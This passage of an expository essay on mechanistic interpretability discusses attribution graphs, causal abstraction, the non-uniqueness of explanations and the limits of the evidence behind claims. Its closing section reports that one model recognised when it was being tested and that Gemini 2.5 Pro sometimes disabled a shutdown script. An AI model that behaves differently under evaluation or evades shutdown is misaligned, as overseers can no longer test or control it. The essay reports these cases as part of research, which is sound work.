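To study a single prompt, they therefore make two further changes. They add an *error term* at each layer and token, equal to the MLP block's real output minus the transcoder's approximation of it. They also fix the attention patterns, and the numbers used to rescale activations, at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The result, the *local replacement model*, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match even if the transcoder is very poor, since they grow to cover whatever it gets wrong, so the match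 is not evidence that the features are right.

Fixing the attention patterns makes it possible to divide up credit. An earlier feature can affect both where a head attends and what it moves. With the patterns fixed, only the second effect remains, and each feature's input before the threshold is a simple sum:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

In this sum, $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 1.5 from Texas features, 0.8 from capital features and 0.7 from an error term, for a total of 3. The graph explains the 2.3 that comes from features, but nobody can say what the other 0.7 represents. Error terms also have no incoming connections, so they can't be traced further back.

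### How much of the computation a graph covers

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt, where the model completes an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a *completeness score* of 0.70. A setting that removed fewer nodes kept 236 and raised the score to 0.87.

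The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known sources instead of error terms. A stricter measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the unpruned graph scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement. Losses accumulate along a path, so if researchers can account for 80% of the influence at each of two steps, they can trace only 64% across both.

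The replacement score comes close to measuring what the end-to-end definition requires, but it covers only the paths the graph can represent. A graph could score a perfect 1 without explaining any of the attention patterns.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and it depends on their own judgement and choice of prompts. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and even there they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

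### Checking a graph against the original model

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it with interventions. The graph for the "Austin" prompt had a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with the capital features, to Austin. It also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, as the graph predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer, though it does not rule out the direct route.

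Some of the agreement in such experiments is automatic. The researchers change a feature's activation, hold the MLP outputs at the resulting values up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model run. If feature A connects directly to feature B, the method almost guarantees the predicted change in B because the experiment uses the same connection as the graph. The indirect effects, such as whether B then changes C, and the effect on the model's answer are the informative results.

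The tests were also coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

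In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it. But when they disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later and much less similar after many layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

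Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed when they tested the graphs with interventions, just as they had when they built them. Both the tests and the graphs therefore leave out any effect that works by changing where a head attends, so agreement between them can't show that this omission is harmless.

### When attention is the missing step

On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows information passing directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word, which the theory of induction heads explains. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this omission could count as a step backwards.

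Whether this omission matters depends on what we want to explain. The graph shows how "Sally" reached the output once the heads had attended to it, but leaves out the step that made the model say "Sally" and not "visiting". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model selected that option.

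In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's attention score for two tokens, before the model turns the scores into weights, is a product of the residual streams at those tokens. If we describe each stream as a sum of features, we can multiply out the product:

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j+\text{terms for biases and errors}$$

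Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the streams at the query and key tokens, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of their features, the vectors $f$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ comes from the head's weights. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculated which heads carried each connection in the graph.

For the "Sally" prompt, the researchers found that some heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier given the first "Sally" the information that the word before it was "Aunt". When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what the important heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. In the usual account of induction, a head matches a token with its own earlier occurrence. Here, the heads also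 appear to use whether the name belongs to an aunt or uncle.

For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that favour tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice. They had suspected something similar in March but could not test it with the original graphs.

Some of the gap remains. How much a head attends to one token depends on its scores for the others, so a full explanation also has to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues had to look for such effects by hand, and they left the role of word position for later work. Their method also uses features of the residual stream instead of a transcoder, so effects through MLP blocks are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

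Other follow-up work has made the graphs available to more people. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a public version for models with freely available weights, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) tested its library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. These tools let outsiders check published graphs but don't make the graphs more complete. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) still starts from the premise that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Barez and colleagues also list incompleteness among the field's open problems.

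### Other things the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues leave many features out of their simplified diagrams because they consider them "boring". In an addition problem, for example, many active features only indicate that the prompt is about numbers or make a number more likely as the answer. An explanation of why the model answered 95 rather than 94 can leave these features out, but they are essential to explaining why it produced a number at all.

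Inactive features are a more serious omission. The graphs normally show only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not one about the invented "Michael Batkin", researchers have to mention features that are inactive in the Jordan prompt. They found these features by comparing the two prompts, so a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have been enough.

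Sometimes the error terms hide the interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The graph therefore could not explain how the model recognised the request as harmful.

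The transcoder can also change the order of events. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, and it is enough if we only want to know that the word "Copenhagen" led to "Denmark". But features for Copenhagen and Denmark also seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the merged graph cannot show this. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the merged graph misrepresents how the answer builds up.

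### Idealisations, gaps and remainders

These omissions differ in what researchers know about them. In an *idealisation*, researchers deliberately treat the network as simpler than it is. A *sketch with a known gap*, like the mechanism sketches that Piccinini and Craver describe, identifies a step without explaining how it happens. Researchers can measure the size of an *unexplained remainder* but do not know what it contains.

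| Omission | Example in an attribution graph | Where to look in a paper | How to test whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealisation | One feature replaces a chain of similar steps in several layers | The assumptions of the method | Remove the simplification and see whether the conclusion changes |
| Known gap | "Sally" reaches the output, but the graph doesn't show why heads attend to it | Stated limitations, and vague verbs such as "selects" or "retrieves" | Intervene on the missing step and see whether the answer changes |
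| Unexplained remainder | Error terms | Reconstruction errors, or a faithfulness score below 100% | Remove or alter the remainder and see whether the answer changes |

Fixing the attention patterns is a reasonable idealisation if the heads would attend to much the same places in both of the cases being compared. For the "Sally" prompt, the cases differ in where the heads attend, so fixing the patterns removes the step that needs explaining. If a paper states the assumption but never tests it, readers can't tell whether the omission is harmless or a serious gap.

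The size of an unexplained remainder is also a poor guide to its importance. Nanda and colleagues' addition network did better once they removed the part of its scores that their algorithm left unexplained, so that part did not produce the correct answers. The indirect-object circuit did well on faithfulness, but completeness tests found much larger gaps. If a model only weakly prefers one answer to another, even a small remainder could contain the whole difference between them.

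Readers also need to check whether a score describes a graph or a simplified diagram of it. Ameisen and colleagues calculate completeness for their graphs, but deliberately do not measure how well the simplified diagrams account for the output, because those diagrams omit the "boring" features. A completeness score of 0.70 for a graph with 55 nodes therefore does not apply to the handful of labelled boxes that illustrate it.

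## Can several different algorithms be correct descriptions of one network?

A good explanation can leave out a lot, so a different explanation, with other parts or another algorithm, might pass the same tests equally well. To find out whether this happens, researchers need a precise test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The most developed test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which compares interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm.

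### Swapping intermediate values

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third, so perhaps the network does too:

$$S = X + Y, \qquad \text{output} = S + Z$$

The hypothesis also needs an *alignment*, which says where in the network to find each variable. Suppose a group of neurons, L, holds S.

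To test this, a researcher picks a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, and a source input, such as 4, 5, 6. The researcher runs the network on the source, saves the activations of L, and inserts them during a run on the base. If L holds X + Y, the network should add the source's 4 + 5 to the base's 3 and output 12.

This is activation patching with a hypothesis that predicts the exact result. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the main theoretical paper on the subject, shows that causal mediation analysis is a special case in which the algorithm is a chain from input to mediator to output.

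A single swap is weak evidence. With these two inputs, L could hold any two of the three numbers' sum and the answer would still be 12. A less regular source input separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| Y + Z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| X + Z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
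| X + Y + Z | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs. If the network gives the predicted output for all of them, and a similar test succeeds for Z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

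$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

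Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ and $A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm on the base after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. If the outputs agree for 900 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.9. Mueller and colleagues use this score in the part of their benchmark that tests methods for locating variables.

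The score can show that a hypothesis is wrong. Geiger and Lu's team tested two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another. One was based on BERT, an early Google language model. It got 88% of the hardest examples right, and its internal representations partly matched an algorithm from logic. The other, a simpler network, got 46% right and showed no such match.

### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

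Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, which they first trained until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They tested seven hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. Three were that the layer held one of the numbers separately, three were that it held the sum of two, and one was that it held the complete sum.

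A variable may be spread over many neurons that also do other things, so the researchers rotated the activations into new coordinates, swapped up to 256 of those instead of whole neurons, and rotated back. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until as many swaps as possible give the predicted output.

Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, "X + Y first" was only partly accurate, but it did better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and they got more accurate descriptions by assigning different algorithms to different inputs.

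The hypothesis that a layer held the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer, even early ones where GPT-2 had not yet added anything, because it requires only that the swapped coordinates carry everything that determines the answer. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore stronger evidence when the algorithm has more internal structure, because such a hypothesis can fail in more ways.

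### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Even a perfect score for an algorithm with internal structure does not rule out other algorithms. For example, a network that adds X, Y and Z might have three groups of neurons: one holds X + Y, another holds Y + Z, and the third holds a copy of Y. The output adds the two sums and subtracts Y, which would otherwise count twice. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, this gives 3 + 5 − 2 = 6.

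Suppose a researcher thinks this network adds X and Y first. Replacing the value of X + Y with 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5, 6, gives 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, as predicted, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. The researcher can treat the other two groups together as representing Z, since (Y + Z) − Y = Z. Swapping the values of both groups also gives the predicted result every time.

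But the network is symmetrical, so the hypothesis that it adds Y and Z first also passes all its tests. Both algorithms have an IIA of 1.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often trained networks have more than one explanation of this kind, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

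Méloux and colleagues imitated two common approaches to interpreting a network. In the circuit-first approach, researchers find a part of the network that performs the task and then interpret it. The team tried every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without errors. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

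In the algorithm-first approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as in the addition example. Here the team tried only two formulas for XOR. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each formula.

As the size of each hidden layer increased from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the team had to skip the largest circuits.

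Neither more thorough training nor preferring the simplest circuit seemed likely to solve the problem. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, but these contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### How different are these explanations?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is broad enough to include explanations that are both correct, because a network could contain two working copies of one algorithm.

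The circuit-first search also used a fairly weak test. A subnetwork only had to compute XOR by itself, which is similar to Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test. It did not have to meet their completeness criterion, so the full network may not rely on all 85 circuits.

Some interpretations are also more alike than you might expect from the totals. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Half label one first-layer neuron as NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and its neighbour as NOR (true only if both inputs are false). The other half reverse these labels.

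Both labels are possible because each neuron has three levels of activity. It is most active when both inputs are false, less active when one is true, and least active when both are true. If we count the middle level as "on", the neuron is a NAND gate, and if we count it as "off", it is a NOR gate. If we used three values instead of two, we could describe the neuron as registering how many inputs are true, and we wouldn't have to choose between the two labels. Other interpretations on the list differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs.

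So part of the non-uniqueness comes from forcing every neuron to be a gate with two values, though we can't tell from the totals how large that part is. Swaps are more selective, but they still leave more than one formula. Of 56 possible XOR formulas, only four had a valid alignment with this network.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to language models, because nobody can search them exhaustively for explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute up to four gates at once, they found fewer explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. A language model performs far more tasks but also has far more neurons, so it could have more or less spare capacity for each task.

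### When the alignment does the work

Alignments can also be too flexible. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then compares the results. Another checks whether the first two match, calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output.

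The second algorithm doesn't compare the last two inputs in a separate step. But its two intermediate values agree exactly when those inputs match, so one can define a new variable that records whether the values agree. After this relabelling, the second algorithm is the same as the first.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If researchers may relabel a network's activations with any reversible function, however complicated, they can align any network with any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that:

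- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- no layer loses information about the input
- every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough for its neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task.

The addition example shows why. If the network loses no information, each input produces a different pattern of activations. A complicated enough alignment function can identify the input from its pattern and compute X + Y itself, whether or not the network ever added those numbers. After a swap, the function can select a pattern that happens to produce the predicted answer.

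Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With flexible alignments, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models that were too small to do the task.

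When alignments were limited to rotations and reflections, the scores followed the model's ability much more closely. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer alignment network gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, while scores from the limited alignments came close to perfect only at the end.

That limit is justified if networks encode variables along straight directions in their activations (the *linear representation hypothesis*). But there is good evidence that some variables are not encoded this way, so a search limited to straight directions may miss them. With no limit at all, researchers can "find" any algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit in between. Even the limited alignments sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too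 had learned part of the task.

Testing on new kinds of input offers some protection. The flexible alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on names that had not appeared in their training. If an alignment had found a variable the model really uses, it should have worked on new names too, at least if the model itself did. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which alignments to allow.

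Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. An early answer was that the system's states only have to map onto the program's states. Critics replied that, with a loose enough mapping, almost anything would be running almost any program. David Chalmers and others then required the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if researchers can also define the system's parts however they like.

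Stricter alignments would not remove the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found. They had already limited each variable to a set of whole neurons, without first rotating or relabelling the activations, and several algorithms still passed.

### Features that split

Circuits and alignments both depend on how researchers divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, were meant to find the parts that the network itself uses. But the features they find depend on the settings the researcher chooses, especially how many features the autoencoder can learn.

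In a 2023 study, for example, a small autoencoder learned one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger autoencoder learned three features instead, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. If larger autoencoders only made finer distinctions, using one would be like replacing a map of countries with a map of provinces.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that some features in larger autoencoders combine several features from smaller ones. For instance, a small autoencoder might have separate features for "blue" and "square", and a larger one might add a feature for "blue square". When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, it broke many of them down into simpler ones.

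General and specific features can also interfere with each other. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature activates instead. The type of autoencoder affects how often features split. The paper also reports that two autoencoders can learn different features from the same data, so not all the differences are in level of detail.

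*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) notes that work on features often relies on the assumption that they cannot be broken down further. These results make that assumption hard to defend in general. But an explanation doesn't always need it, since a base64 feature can play a role in a circuit whether or not it splits into three.

### When do two networks share an interpretation?

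It would help to know when two explanations are really the same before counting them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every possible network, but an approximation called *Congruity* compares two models without requiring anyone to specify either one's algorithm. The procedure creates variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then tests whether each variant's activations are more like those of its own original or those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, both results should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If the variants always resemble their own original more,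 the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers. They then built transformers that followed these algorithms and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

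They then returned to sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models use a different one. Congruity scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

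The 0.43 is useful because it expresses sameness as a matter of degree. Zhong and colleagues count the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues count them as one. A graded measure could describe them as partly alike. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so there may be no general answer to whether two algorithms are the same.

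However, researchers cannot use congruity to choose between rival explanations of a single network. They must already have made such a choice to create the variants, because they first have to decide which components lie outside the circuit. If 85 circuits do the task, the variants will depend on which one they start from.

### One true decomposition, or many?

Many researchers hope that a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues quote a 2024 review that describes the field as searching for "the true, disentangled features" and a 2025 paper that compares the search to carving networks at their joints. On this view, feature splitting is a sign that the methods don't work well enough yet.

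Williams and colleagues think this assumption may be false. They regard no level of mechanism as more real than another, so they recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding something often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, we should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches a unique underlying structure.

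This is a good response to the base64 example. The single feature and the three narrower ones belong to one hierarchy, so both descriptions can be correct, just as a cell and its molecules are both real. The broad feature may be enough to explain why a model recognises encoded data, but explaining why it gets the digits wrong may require the narrow ones.

"Blue square" is less straightforward, because it combines "blue" and "square" instead of dividing one of them. But researchers can test whether later components respond to blue squares in a way that their separate responses to blue things and square things don't predict. If they do, the combined feature has its own role in the network. Otherwise, it may only be a convenient summary of the other two.

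Pluralism helps much less with Méloux and colleagues' results, because they deliberately kept the purpose and the type of simplification the same, so their explanations are rival answers to one question.

One could still say that it doesn't matter which description is true, as long as the one we use is useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss a dispute of this kind. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping activations along a learned direction can activate a normally dormant pathway and give a misleading picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found by distributed alignment search still lets researchers predict and control the model.

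That is a fair defence if control is the goal. It does not show that the explanation is mechanistic in the philosophical sense, which requires identifying the parts that produce the behaviour on ordinary runs. A pathway that becomes active only during the experiment fails the matching condition that Craver and colleagues set for such experiments.

Several algorithms can be correct descriptions of one network. The network may run two of them side by side, as some of Zhong and colleagues' networks ran several copies of the Pizza algorithm, or use different ones for different inputs, as GPT-2 seems to when it adds three numbers. One algorithm may also be a less detailed version of another. But if two descriptions conflict about what the same neurons do on the same inputs at the same level of detail, at most one is correct.

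These cases are easy to confuse in the imaginary network that computes both X + Y and Y + Z. Both algorithms correctly predict the effects of swaps, so both are accurate summaries. But it is false that the network adds X and Y *before* it combines Z with anything, or that it adds Y and Z before it combines X with anything. A researcher who examined the three groups of neurons separately would find a more detailed algorithm, which computes both sums and subtracts the overlap. This algorithm would also explain why the other two predicted the effects of swaps correctly.

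Similarly, further experiments could settle some of the disagreements among the XOR interpretations. To test the neuron that could be either a NAND or a NOR gate, researchers could run the network with exactly one true input, so that the correct output is "true", and replace the neuron's activation with the one from a run where both inputs were false. If the neuron is a NAND gate, it is on in both runs, so the output should stay "true". If it is a NOR gate, it would switch from off to on, and the output should change to "false". The result would therefore rule out at least one of the two interpretations. The circuit-first search did not include swaps like this.

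The 159 alignments are harder to deal with because they have already passed every swap. Researchers could look for a more detailed description that explains why they all pass, as in the addition example. If they can't find one, they could report all the alignments and claim only what they have in common.

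## What changes in practice with the meaning chosen?

Several explanations of one network can pass the same tests, so careful researchers may have to stop short of claiming that they have found *the* mechanism. Whether their weaker claim still counts as mechanistic depends on what the word means. The table below applies four tests of whether a result is mechanistic to five kinds of result. One kind of result, the steering vector, is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse requests more often. The narrow technical sense requires causal evidence about a network's intermediate representations, and the checklist is Craver's.

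| Result | Community label | Recovers an algorithm? | Narrow technical sense | Philosophers' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, with no intervention | Depends on the authors | No, at most one intermediate value | No | No |
| Steering vector | Depends on the authors | No | Borderline | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Usually yes | No, at most one intermediate value | Only after an intervention | A candidate part |
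| Indirect-object circuit | Yes | In outline | Yes | In part |
| Modular addition algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The tests differ most in how they classify sparse-autoencoder features. The community label fits these features well because the method spread from Anthropic's work. But Saphra and Wiegreffe treat a sparse autoencoder as a probe that needs no labelled examples and, like other probes, provides no causal evidence on its own. The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this work is more about representations than algorithms, although people still class it as mechanistic. A feature comes closer to the philosophical standard once someone intervenes on it and traces the effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for Dallas.

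Steering vectors are a borderline case of "mechanistic" in the narrow technical sense. Adding one is a causal intervention on the network's internals, but the researcher supplies the vector, so its effect may not show how the model produces the behaviour by itself. Removing the same direction from the model's activations on ordinary prompts would be a better test. If the behaviour disappeared, the model's own activity along that direction probably contributes to it.

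Defining "mechanistic" by research community doesn't determine whether steering counts as mechanistic, because the method has roots in both communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe see an influence on steering from older language-processing research, in which people solved analogies by adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that represent words.

The last two results do well on the first three tests, but the checklist also covers what each part does and whether the omissions matter. Wang and colleagues didn't explain the position signal or the MLP blocks, and Nanda and colleagues left a smaller gap in their explanation of the step where neurons multiply.

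The meaning of "mechanistic" matters to anyone who relies on the label. For example, a company might ask for "mechanistic" evidence that its model will refuse dangerous requests. In the broadest sense of the word, a probe that predicts refusals would be enough, even if nobody could use it to make the model refuse.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal to show how claims can go further than the evidence. It relies on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence for an answer on one rung does not establish an answer on the next.

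In the table, $h$ stands for the activations at some layer and $y$ for whether the model refuses. $do(h:=\tilde h)$ means a researcher sets the activations to $\tilde h$ instead of observing them.

| Question | In symbols | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$ | One can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses this layer to decide |
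| Intervention | $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))\neq p(y)$ | Changing this layer changes refusal in the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)=\text{refusal}$ | The change would have made the model refuse this particular prompt, $x_0$ | What would happen on other prompts |

A successful probe does not prove that one can control the model, though it is often treated as proof. If every refused prompt in a probe's training data mentions a weapon, the probe may learn to detect weapons. It will then predict refusals very well on similar data, but strengthening the direction it found might only make the model talk about weapons. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can be accurate even when an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the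 refusal. They cite a 2024 study in which steering along directions that a probe could read accurately did not reliably change behaviour.

Controlling a model's behavior with a vector does not prove that the model represents the intended concept. A vector that makes a model refuse may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want the vector to work on new kinds of text, affect little besides refusal and combine predictably with other interventions before concluding that it corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation.

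Joshi and colleagues think researchers can rarely verify counterfactual claims. Anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. Without its name mover heads, GPT-2 small would still have preferred "Mary" if the backup heads were free to take over. If researchers hold the other heads fixed, as in path patching, the name movers matter a great deal. Both results are correct, so the claim "the model needs its name movers" is ambiguous unless researchers specify whether they held the other heads fixed.

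Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them to see how often such mismatches occur. Readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. For instance, papers reported activation patching results with phrases such as "the circuit", which suggests there is no other circuit.

The audit was a pilot study, and its result depended on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs. They could count "encodes" as a strong causal claim, although some researchers use it to mean only that a probe can recover the information. The result therefore shows how easily readers could misunderstand the papers, but it doesn't show that half the claims are false.

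### Should researchers still try to reverse-engineer whole networks?

Some researchers now judge their work mainly by whether it solves a practical problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In his summary of the post, Nanda says that progress towards that goal had disappointed them, and that most existing techniques don't work well on the important behaviours seen today, which often involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

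The team recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and measuring progress towards it on a *proxy task*, a concrete problem researchers can study today. It also recommends trying simple methods first.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

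Whether this work is mechanistic depends on the definition. The DeepMind team uses "mechanistic" for work with a model's internals and "interpretability" for work that aims at understanding. By these definitions, the Sonnet experiment counts as mechanistic but not as interpretability, because it aimed to control the model. The team used to limit itself to work that met both definitions, but now accepts work that meets either one.

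Some of the team's work does not involve examining a model's internals. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

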